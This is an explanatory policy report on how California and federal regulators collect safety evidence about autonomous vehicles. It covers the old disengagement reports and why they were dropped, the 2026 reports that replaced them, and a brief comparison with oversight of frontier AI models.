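# How approval, self-certification and incident reporting shape the safety evidence that AI companies produce

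## Three kinds of safety rule and the evidence each one asks for

Governments regulate the safety of a new technology in three main ways. They can require a company to get permission before it tests or sells a product, let the company itself declare that the product meets the rules, or collect reports of failures and injuries once people are using the product. Each approach produces different safety evidence, meaning the test results, measurements, incident records and arguments that people use to judge how dangerous a product is. Automated driving in the United States is useful for comparing the three because all of them apply to the same cars and the public records go back more than a decade. Lawmakers now face the same choice for the most capable AI models.

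### One robotaxi and three agencies

Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. By September 2025 it was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Suppose one of its robotaxis in San Francisco completes a ride, then freezes in a traffic lane until a Waymo employee comes to drive it away. While it is stopped, another car runs into it and the other driver is hurt.

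The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, collects data on rides. Waymo sends it a quarterly table listing the time, place, miles and vehicle for each trip. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) added a separate record for each citation, collision and complaint, which companies had previously reported only as totals. It also added reports on stoppages, which would cover the frozen car.

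The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gets a separate report of the freeze. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a company must report each time a driverless car stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. The report states how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. The DMV also receives crash reports and total miles.

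The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, learns only about the crash in this sequence, through a standing order on crash reporting that it first issued in 2021. NHTSA issues no permits, and its order does not require companies to report their mileage, as Chen and Shladover (2024) point out in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*.

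The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving a large expansion of Waymo's service, explains how the split follows each agency's legal duties. The DMV decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads. The CPUC then checks that the company has the DMV permit, insurance, and a Passenger Safety Plan covering matters such as how riders find the right car and reach a human during the ride. NHTSA sets federal vehicle standards and collects the crash reports.

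This division affects which evidence each agency considers. San Diego's transit agency protested against the expansion, arguing that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. It cited a San Francisco power outage in December 2025 that had left Waymo cars stopped in the streets. CPUC staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during such disruptions, but they rejected the protest. They wrote that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads and that their own review covered only the passenger plan. The DMV had approved the expansion in November 2025, a month before the outage.

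### Some terms from automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions. Driver assistance can steer and brake, but a human must constantly supervise it. Reporting duties depend on which of the two a car is using. Tesla, like Waymo, sells rides in California, but a human driver supervises its software. According to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, in the newsletter Road to Autonomy, Tesla offers these rides under the same charter permit that a limousine company holds and doesn't have to submit the quarterly filings that the CPUC requires from Waymo. The federal crash order does cover some driver assistance, so a serious crash in either company's car could still be reported to NHTSA.

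A test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report disengagements, which occur when a vehicle is switched out of autonomous mode because a failure is detected or safety requires it.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is meant to work. Waymo's approved domain in California covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in 2022, and has since expanded to parts of Los Angeles, San José and more of the state.

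Exposure is the amount of use, usually miles driven, during which the counted events occurred. The California State Assembly paper said that automated vehicle companies had reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the previous twelve months. Without the miles driven, nobody can tell whether a rise in that count comes from worse driving or from more cars on the road.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing half of the 2026 rules, lists fourteen elements that a safety case should address, including validation testing and incident handling. The company files a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence behind it, but it can keep the underlying test data unless the DMV asks for more.

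### Approval, self-certification and surveillance

The three kinds of rule are easiest to tell apart by who must show what, when they must show it, and what happens if they do not.

| Kind of rule | Who must show what | When | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company must satisfy an authority that the product is safe enough | Before public testing or sale | The company gets no permit and may not proceed |
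| Self-certification | The maker must declare that the product meets written standards | Before sale, with no check by an authority | The maker may not sell; if the declaration proves wrong, it may face a recall or penalties |
| Post-market surveillance | The company must report harm or failures | After the product is in use | The company may face penalties for not reporting, but the product stays in use unless an authority acts |

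California approves autonomous vehicles in stages. A manufacturer must first test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can then get permits to test on public roads, first with a test driver and later without one. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must complete these phases before it can apply to deploy its vehicles, which includes charging the public for rides.

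The authority can also withdraw part of a permit it has granted. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that the DMV had banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". In the 2026 rules, this phrase means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish before acting. Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). To get such a restriction lifted, a company has to send the DMV data on how it has dealt with the problem, so the burden of producing evidence stays with the company even after it has its permit.

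Federal vehicle law works by self-certification. As the California regulation *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00* summarizes it, nobody may sell a motor vehicle for use on public roads unless the manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption from them. The certification covers only what the standards cover. Chen and Shladover found that, as of 2024, no federal standard dealt with how an automated driving system behaves in traffic, so a manufacturer could truthfully certify a robotaxi without showing anything about how well it drives.

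Post-market surveillance tracks what happens after a product goes on sale. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, present the well-established system for medical devices as a model for automated vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration requires device manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions, and publishes the reports so that competitors as well as regulators can learn from them.

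Approval and surveillance produce evidence on very different scales. A test of 50,000 miles can expose a system that fails often, but it is far too short to measure how often one causes severe injuries. The California State Assembly paper lists only seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths among all the reports NHTSA had received from automated vehicle companies since 2021. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Measuring rare harms takes distances of that order, and in practice the evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers.

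### From an event to a public record

A rule can affect four steps: creating the evidence, for example by running a test; recording it; giving the record to the regulator, which the company does; and publishing it. A rule can change one step without changing the others.

California's data recorder rule is a simple example. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the other half of the 2026 rules, requires every deployed vehicle to capture its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be kept for three years, but the rule does not by itself give the DMV or the public access to it.

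The minimum test mileage requirement applies at the first step because it makes companies generate driving data they might otherwise collect later or not at all. The new reports on stalled cars apply at the third step. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, a figure that could only have come from the company's own records. But according to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had known about stalled cars only through social media and the news.

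The public may not see everything a company reports to its regulator. In April 2024, the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page offered every quarterly report for download, but cells that a company claimed were confidential were marked "REDACTED". Waymo had made such claims for every quarter since deployment reporting began in 2022, and the page listed them all as still under review. In a 2026 filing, Waymo chose to disclose some data about stoppages, but said that this did not waive its claims over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports.

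Redactions limit what outsiders can work out. To compare robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, Chen and Shladover had to rely on Uber's figures for 2020. Lyft's data for that year were only 30 percent complete, and in 2021 both companies redacted much of the trip data they filed with the state. The study's human baseline therefore came from one company in the first year of the pandemic.

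### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and each law that regulates such models sets its own threshold. The developer holds most of the evidence about a model because it trains the model, chooses and runs most of the tests before release, keeps the usage logs, and decides how much access outside researchers get. Robotaxis, by contrast, fail in public, so San Francisco officials could build up a picture of stalled cars from 911 calls before any rule required companies to report them. No bystander can report a model that behaves dangerously in a test inside the company, so outsiders depend on the developer for evidence unless a rule applies or an outside tester is involved.

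### Real regimes are mixtures

Few real systems fit into just one row of the table. California's permit, for example, is an approval regime because the DMV can refuse it, but much of what the DMV approves is the manufacturer's own statements. Under the California DMV deployment rules, the company certifies that it has driven the required miles, that its vehicles meet the federal standards (which manufacturers also self-certify), and that they can detect and respond to road situations as traffic law requires. It also certifies that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied", based on the results, that they are safe for public roads. The company signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV then uses this material to decide whether it too is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

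The threat of perjury deters lying, but it does much less to prevent weak testing, because a company can honestly believe that a poor set of tests is good enough. Unlike plain self-certification, the permit process lets the DMV demand more information, bring in outside experts to review the safety case, or reject the application. How much this improves the evidence depends on how forcefully the DMV uses those powers.

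Surveillance also affects the permit. An applicant for deployment must give the DMV the crash reports it sent to NHTSA in the previous year, and a permit holder must send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report the same day it files the report. If the driving system is under an open federal recall, the DMV can suspend the affected vehicles immediately. If the federal government drops its crash reporting requirement, companies in California will still have to send the DMV the same reports in the same format.

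## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Between 2014 and 2026, every company that tested autonomous vehicles on California's public roads had to report its disengagements to the DMV, which published the reports annually. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the reports as one of the most visible sources of public data on automated driving. Readers usually divided a company's test miles by its disengagements and took a higher result to mean a better or safer system. But miles per disengagement also depended on where a company tested, how it trained its test drivers and which events it decided to report.

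### What each report contained

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the text of the former section 227.50, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode that followed a detected failure of the technology, or that happened because safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a driverless car, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. The definition did not cover a test driver taking over to park at the end of a shift.

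Each annual report covered December to November. For every disengagement, the company stated the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It also had to describe the cause in language that a non-technical person could follow, including factors such as weather, construction or a collision. The report also listed each vehicle's monthly miles in autonomous mode. A new company could wait almost two years before filing its first report, because the first reporting period ran until November 30 of the year after it got its permit.

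The DMV released tables with one row per disengagement. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combined 6,584 of these rows from 21 manufacturers for a machine-learning analysis. Each row had nine columns. Four identified the company, permit, vehicle and date, and another four gave the road type, who started the disengagement, whether a driver was present and whether the car could operate without one. Only the last column, a free-text field, described what had happened. No column recorded the car's speed or how close it had come to a crash.

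Companies also gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argued that a reader couldn't tell whether five disengagements had happened over 10 miles or 10,000. That is true for any particular road or neighborhood, but the monthly mileage does allow an average for each vehicle. The researchers spent four months collecting data with autonomous vehicles from a laboratory at the University of California San Diego, and proposed maps showing where interventions happen.

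### What the reports left out

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last annual reports, lists what companies could leave out: simulation, driving on private roads, testing in other states and driver assistance. Driver assistance falls below Level 3 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body.

*Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reported that Tesla had recorded no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for six years in a row. Tesla's supervised software falls below the Level 3 threshold for reporting, so people could drive with it every day without adding a mile to the reports. The zero means that Tesla did no testing under the permit, and it can't be used to judge how well the software drives.

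The exemption for deployment permits left even more driving out of the reports. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the final reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025. They logged 4,498,066 the year before, including 552,895 without a driver, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The year before that, they logged 9,068,861, including 3,267,792 without a driver, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). All companies together therefore drove about 23 million test miles in three years. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state over roughly the same period, so most of its driving must have fallen outside the reports.

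California legislators tried to close this gap in 2024 with a bill, *CA AB3061*, that would have required manufacturers to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations whether a vehicle was in testing or deployment. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Its chief executive, Jeff Farrah, said in a statement carried by Heavy Duty Trucking that the bill would create "contradictory standards" and duplicate work the state was already doing. The wider reporting requirement never took effect, and in February 2026 the California DMV still listed deployed vehicles as exempt. As a result, the disengagement reports left out a company's driving once its system was good enough to carry paying passengers.

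### Choices the rule left to companies

A company had to decide whether safety had required each takeover. This was hard to know, because once the test driver had taken over, nobody could see what the car would have done. The company could replay the scene in simulation with the software still in control. If the simulated car coped, the company could conclude that the takeover was unnecessary and leave it out of the report.

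A DMV draft of April 2025 would have required companies to report a takeover even if they later found through simulation that "no disengagement was necessary" (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) had already noted that some manufacturers chose not to report manual disengagements they considered unnecessary, and warned that such differences could make the data incomparable between manufacturers and between years. These manufacturers were not necessarily breaking the rule, which covered only the takeovers that safety required.

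The annual reports also left out some disengagements that companies had described in crash reports. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found these omissions by comparing the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with the reports that companies with testing permits had to file for every collision. Some of the omissions may have been legal, for example if a driver had switched the system off as a precaution and the company judged that safety had not required it.

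Companies also decided how cautious their test drivers should be. A company can tell its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble or to give the software a chance to recover. Its engineers also set the level of uncertainty at which the software hands control back to the driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists changes to this threshold among the reasons the disengagement rate can change. A new version that hands over earlier may be safer and still produce more disengagements.

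Companies also choose the roads, hours and weather in which they test. Lin and colleagues point out that a disengagement rate reflects both the system's behavior and the test conditions. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) notes that Zoox, a robotaxi developer, tested in downtown San Francisco. A company that drove the same number of miles on quiet suburban roads would meet far fewer cyclists, double-parked trucks and construction crews.

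The amount of testing also varied. The same study found that 34 manufacturers reported disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019, but it used data from only four, Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, because they had tested extensively. According to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023), Google and its successor Waymo accounted for 73 percent of the 3.7 million autonomous miles that companies reported between September 2014 and November 2018, while Apple accounted for 2 percent, or about 74,000 miles. The study attributed the large differences between companies mostly to how far each had developed its technology, but said that differences in how companies described disengagements might also contribute. The reports don't contain the information needed to separate these two causes.

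Finally, companies chose how to word the causes. For the same event, one company might write that another driver behaved recklessly, while another might write that its own software failed to predict a lane change. The DMV had no uniform format before 2017, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* found that it still didn't require uniform terms for causes after that, so the researchers had to read the descriptions and create their own categories. They attributed none of the 41 disengagements they examined that were involved in crashes to problems with perception, hardware or software. That may be accurate, but it relies on descriptions written by the companies that built those systems.

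Other researchers tried to automate this work. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from the reports released from 2014 to 2020. Such software can't recover a cause that the company left out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concluded that the DMV's data was not enough to identify the underlying cause of a failure, which would require access to a testing program's logs.

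### Two identical systems with different figures

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Companies A and B run the same software in the same cars on the same streets, and each drives 100,000 miles. In each fleet, the software detects a fault and hands control to the test driver 10 times. Another 100 times, a car does something that would worry an attentive driver, such as braking late or drifting toward a parked truck. If nobody intervened, the car would recover in 96 of these cases and crash in four.

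Company A tells its test drivers to take over as soon as they are worried, so they take over 100 times. Company B tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, so they take over 20 times. Those 20 include all four dangerous cases, but in one the driver reacts too late and the car hits a cyclist. Company B then replays the 20 takeovers in simulation and reports only the four in which the simulated car crashes.

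| | Company A | Company B, all takeovers reported | Company B, after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Handovers by the software | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Takeovers by test drivers | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Disengagements reported | 110 | 30 | 14 |
| Miles per disengagement | 909 | 3,333 | 7,143 |

Company B's published figure is almost eight times as good as company A's, even though the software is equally good in both fleets and B's testing was more dangerous. B would have to report the crash separately, but in the disengagement data the crash is one of 14 events and has the same weight as a takeover that prevented any harm.

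The problem is that readers of the reports could not tell which companies had filtered their takeovers or check the simulators, rather than the use of simulation itself. If company A filtered its 100 takeovers in the same way, it would also be left with four, the same figure as the other company. If the simulations were accurate, the filtered count would measure danger better than the raw one.

A company could also raise its figure by changing its routes. If company A drove another 50,000 miles on an easy stretch of freeway and had five more disengagements, its total would become 115 disengagements in 150,000 miles, or 1,304 miles per disengagement. Its figure would improve by 43 percent without any change to its software. Moving its hardest tests to a private track or to another state, where they would not count, could have a similar effect.

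The same calculation makes a company look worse when it becomes more cautious. If company B responded to its crash by adopting A's policies for both driving and reporting, its figure would fall from 7,143 to 909 in the next report. A company's figure would probably also fall if it started testing at night or in heavy rain, although such testing is how it would find the weaknesses it needs to fix before it removes the test driver.

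### How the figure became a ranking

The reports were meant to give insight into each permit holder's activities, and the DMV said in its last announcement that they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Journalists compared the companies anyway. techyes.pages.dev's *Google waymo self driving car disengagement dmv california*, apparently a copy of a 2017 article from the technology site The Verge, described Waymo as "miles ahead". CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019), written for the repair industry, said that performance varied widely across companies.

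thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, apparently another copy of a Verge article, went through the companies one by one and put Waymo's rate for 2019 at 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 13,219 miles. That rate is an incomplete measure of how well Waymo's system drove because, as the article noted, the bulk of Waymo's fleet was in the Phoenix area, where its driving did not count toward the California figure.

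Journalists knew about the weaknesses. techyes.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* warned that companies had "a lot of leeway" in reporting and that the resulting picture could be misleading. It also called the reports the public's best glimpse into autonomous vehicle testing on public roads. People who wanted to compare the companies had little else to go on, which helps explain why they kept using the ranking despite the warnings.

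Once a published number affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve the number itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. Disengagement counts were especially easy to improve this way because a company could change its instructions to test drivers in an afternoon, while reducing disengagements through better software takes years of engineering.

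There is little evidence that companies did this. The studies show that reporting practices differed and that events were missing from the reports, but not that any company chose its routes or trained its drivers to look better. There are also good reasons to start testing on easy roads or to leave out takeovers that turn out to have been unnecessary. However, even if every company had acted in good faith, the figure would be unreliable for comparing them, because their policies differed and readers could not see how.

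Publishing disengagement figures may also have kept some companies out of the program. The 2017 article about Waymo suggested that the duty to report disengagements was probably one reason Uber refused to get a California testing permit. The DMV then revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars. The link to reporting was the journalist's inference, and Uber may have had other reasons. If the inference was right, the rule kept the DMV from getting safety evidence that Uber would otherwise have provided.

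### The case for keeping the reports

Despite these weaknesses, the reports were valuable to the public because no other state required companies to publish their mileage and the causes of takeovers every year. The reports continued for more than a decade and grew with the industry. CollisionWeek counted 48 annual reports for the 2018 reporting year, covering more than 2 million miles, up from about 500,000 miles the year before.

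The mileage was valuable in its own right because it was reported for each test vehicle by month and could be used to calculate crash rates, which the federal crash reports don't allow because they lack mileage. California's reports also covered problems that did not end in a crash, which are much more common than crashes and can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

The series was more useful for following one company over time than for comparing several. If a company keeps its routes, driver training and reporting policy the same, a sudden rise in disengagements after a software update probably reflects a real change in how the software performs. Outsiders rarely know whether they did stay the same, but the DMV could ask the company.

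In April 2025 the DMV still considered the reports useful. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* said that disengagements could alert it to situations that were difficult for a driving system. The DMV used the reports to start conversations with manufacturers about how they were developing their systems and fixing problems, and planned to continue. It also wanted companies to use the reports to summarize their testing when they applied to test without a driver. None of these uses requires companies' figures to be comparable.

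### Why the DMV ended them

The DMV first tried to improve the reports. Its April 2025 draft would have made them monthly, with standard categories. Companies would have had to report every takeover the test driver thought appropriate, regardless of what a later simulation showed. The only exceptions were disengagements the company expected, either as part of a planned test or because the car had reached the geographic edge of its operational design domain.

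Companies objected strongly. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which summarizes the comments and the DMV's replies, says that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports, but individual companies wanted different things:

- Nuro, which develops automated driving systems, asked the DMV to abolish disengagement reporting and collect data on hard braking and stalled vehicles.
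- Volkswagen suggested replacing it with harsh braking, system failures and traffic violations.
- Daimler Truck wanted the DMV to rely on safety cases, federal crash reports and police notices of traffic violations.
- Waymo wanted to retire the reports for experienced companies that test with a driver in the car.
- Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, criticized the draft's broad definition and asked for quarterly reports on objective, safety-relevant measures.
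- Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, also asked for quarterly reports.
- Waabi, another truck developer, wanted to report only on driving in California.
- Tesla called the wider reporting burdensome and said it could misrepresent how its vehicles performed.

Cost was part of the argument. Waymo estimated that the draft rules as a whole would cost it tens of millions of dollars over the first two years, partly because of the wider disengagement reports.

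In December 2025 the DMV published a revised draft without the requirement. The California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* said that it had received input from industry, local governments, labor organizations and advocacy groups. On this point the DMV adopted the companies' argument. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* said that stakeholders wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations", and the final statement credited "many industry comments". Under the 2026 rules, instead of disengagements, companies report system failures that make a test driver take over and immobilizations of driverless cars.

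Waymo had proposed a more radical change for experienced companies. They would have stopped reporting disengagements and hard braking, and instead compared their rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and police-reported crashes with those of human drivers. The DMV called this a "compelling alternative" to indicators such as disengagements, but rejected it because smaller companies don't drive enough to produce statistically meaningful crash rates and because the DMV wanted information in near real time.

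The DMV ultimately concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is in the car, and so are weak evidence of whether the system failed. This is a good argument against comparing companies by their raw counts, but a weaker one against the rule California actually had. The DMV's final statement describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, but section 227.50 covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. The description better fits the DMV's own April 2025 draft.

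The draft would have fixed some of the old rule's problems. Companies could no longer have used simulation to remove takeovers from the count, and standard categories would have made causes easier to compare. But companies would still have chosen which roads to test on and what to tell their test drivers. The draft would probably have penalized caution more than the old rule did, because every takeover by a nervous driver would have counted. In the invented example, company A would still have reported 110 disengagements and company B 30, so company B would still have looked much safer even though its car hit a cyclist.

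## What California collects instead, and how it has used its new powers

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that replaced the annual disengagement report with four routine reports, on system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles driven. Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports, whichever permit they hold. The new reports leave companies less room to decide what counts as a reportable event, but they still miss some dangerous driving. The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations, and in November it used this power to take Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways.

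The California DMV's testing rules and the California DMV's deployment rules require these reports:

| Report | Trigger | Testing permits | Deployment permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Monthly | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 cars, in which a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly | Quarterly |
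| Hard braking | The system slows the car by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Monthly | No routine report |
| Miles driven | Any driving in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crash | Any crash in California that the federal reporting order covers | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |

Companies file their reports on DMV templates with fixed fields and units. If nothing happened during the period, they have to report that too, so the DMV can tell a clean record from a missing report. The monthly reports started in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, and the first quarterly reports cover July to September. It is too early to tell whether companies are changing their behavior to improve their numbers.

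### System failures

A system failure is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from driving reliably. The software or the test driver may detect the fault, but the company decides whether a malfunction caused the takeover. Under the old rule, the company had to decide whether safety required the takeover.

Under the new rule, a company can no longer leave a failure out of its reports because a later simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. For each failure, it must also give the time, the coordinates and a cause from a fixed list that includes software, hardware, weather, construction and lost communication.

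It is less clear whether bad driving counts as a system failure when nothing is broken. A car may drift toward a parked truck because its software misjudged the gap, even though every part worked as designed. Engineers treat this separately from malfunctions and call it "safety of the intended function". The definition of a system failure includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which a company could read broadly or narrowly. The California DMV's final statement of reasons supports a narrow reading, because it distinguishes system failures from precautionary and routine takeovers.

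On that reading, the two invented companies with identical software would now report the same number of events. Each would report the 10 handovers that happened after its software detected a fault, regardless of what it told its test drivers, so Company A would no longer look worse for having careful drivers. But the failure reports could omit the four situations in each fleet that would have ended in a crash without a driver, because the cars were working as designed.

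The count also depends on how well the software detects its own faults. A company that improves its fault detection may report more failures at first, even though its cars are safer.

### Stalled cars and the San Francisco blackout

A power outage knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to the California State Assembly, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get stopped cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself to demand that the company take its robotaxis off the streets.

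Waymo did not have to report any of this as disengagements, because it carried passengers under a deployment permit. Even in a test fleet, a driverless car waiting at a dark traffic signal might not count as a disengagement, because the car may still be in autonomous mode.

The new immobilization reports cover driverless cars that get stuck in this way. The company's remote staff usually detect the stoppage, but police and bystanders can see it too, so it is harder to leave out of a report than a software fault. Each report describes what the staff tried and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 meters.

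Many of Waymo's 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the blackout might still not qualify as immobilizations. The Assembly paper uses the blackout as an example of immobilization, but also says that the Waymo cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocks an intersection for 20 minutes and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. A car that moves again after a remote assistant guides it without steering it arguably doesn't meet the definition either, although the reporting form has an option for cars moved by a remote assistant's command. The definition has no minimum duration, so a company might have to report a short stop that ends with a person driving the car away, but not a much longer one that ends with the car driving itself away.

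The definition rewards companies for getting cars moving without sending someone out, which is usually good for traffic. It could also tempt a company to leave a car waiting for remote help when sending a driver would clear the lane sooner. The required fields do not include the cause of the stop. In 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Stops like these would look the same in the data as software failures unless the DMV asked for more information.

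San Francisco had been complaining about stalled cars for years. In January 2023 its County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city, citing 911 calls about cars that had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. The authority thought these calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. State legislators responded to the city's concerns with a 2024 law requiring a dedicated emergency phone line. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer it within 30 seconds. They also have to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an emergency official's request.

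### Hard braking, mileage and crashes

The car's own sensors detect hard braking, and the numerical threshold leaves the company almost no discretion. A speed reduction of 3 m/s is about 7 mph, and a deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity. A car that brakes at exactly 5 m/s² for half a second loses only 2.5 m/s, so it has to brake somewhat harder or longer to count.

The report gives the type of object that made the system brake, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it. One option is "no recognized object", which helps the DMV distinguish a car that braked for a pedestrian from one that braked for nothing and might have been hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited in the Assembly paper.

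The metric rewards software that anticipates trouble and slows down early. A company could also lower its count by limiting how hard its cars can brake, which would be dangerous, or by testing on roads with speed limits below 35 mph, which include most residential streets. Braking by the test driver doesn't count, so a company whose drivers take over early will report fewer events.

Companies do not have to file routine braking reports for deployed vehicles. A company has to include the previous 12 months of hard braking in its first application for deployment, but once its cars carry paying passengers, it has to provide this information only if the DMV asks for it. The disengagement reports had a similar gap.

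Mileage reports, by contrast, now cover deployed vehicles. Companies take these figures from their vehicle logs and have little discretion over them. The DMV can use them to calculate a robotaxi service's crashes and immobilizations per mile. But the reports don't break mileage down by speed limit or road type, so the DMV still can't calculate how often cars brake hard on the roads where companies must report it.

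Under the 2018 rules, only companies with testing permits had to send the DMV crash reports. The DMV can now also ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

### Evidence from police and the public

The routine reports all come from the company, but under the rules the DMV also gets evidence from other people. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as potentially dangerous.

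These notices are weaker than ordinary traffic tickets. The California State Assembly paper noted that they carry no specified penalty and that it was unclear what the DMV would do with them. It also objected that police do not have to send the DMV a copy. This is true of traffic stops, where the officer leaves the notice in the car, but the final rules require the officer to send a copy in other situations.

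The DMV can also question a company about an incident it learns of from another agency, the public or "publicly accessible platforms", which would include social media. It can ask the company to identify every similar incident and provide video and the software version. If the company doesn't respond, the DMV can suspend its permit.

### What a company must show before its next permit

Permit applications no longer have to include disengagement counts. To test without a driver, a company submits its mileage, along with the previous year's crash reports and records of system failures and hard braking. To deploy a driverless service, it submits records of immobilizations instead of system failures.

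The old rules set no minimum mileage between permits. A company now has to drive at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, on public roads "throughout" its operational design domain. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph or less need only 10,000. Truck developers can drive up to 400,000 of their miles in other states if they give the DMV the same reports on that testing. A company that wants to add a new area or type of road, or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, has to drive half the usual minimum first.

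The company certifies these miles and decides how to distribute them within the domain. For light vehicles, no set share has to be driven at night, in rain or near construction. The 50,000-mile minimum is also small for a large fleet. Waymo averaged about 61,000 miles a day in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The requirement mainly keeps newcomers from moving to driverless cars with hardly any testing.

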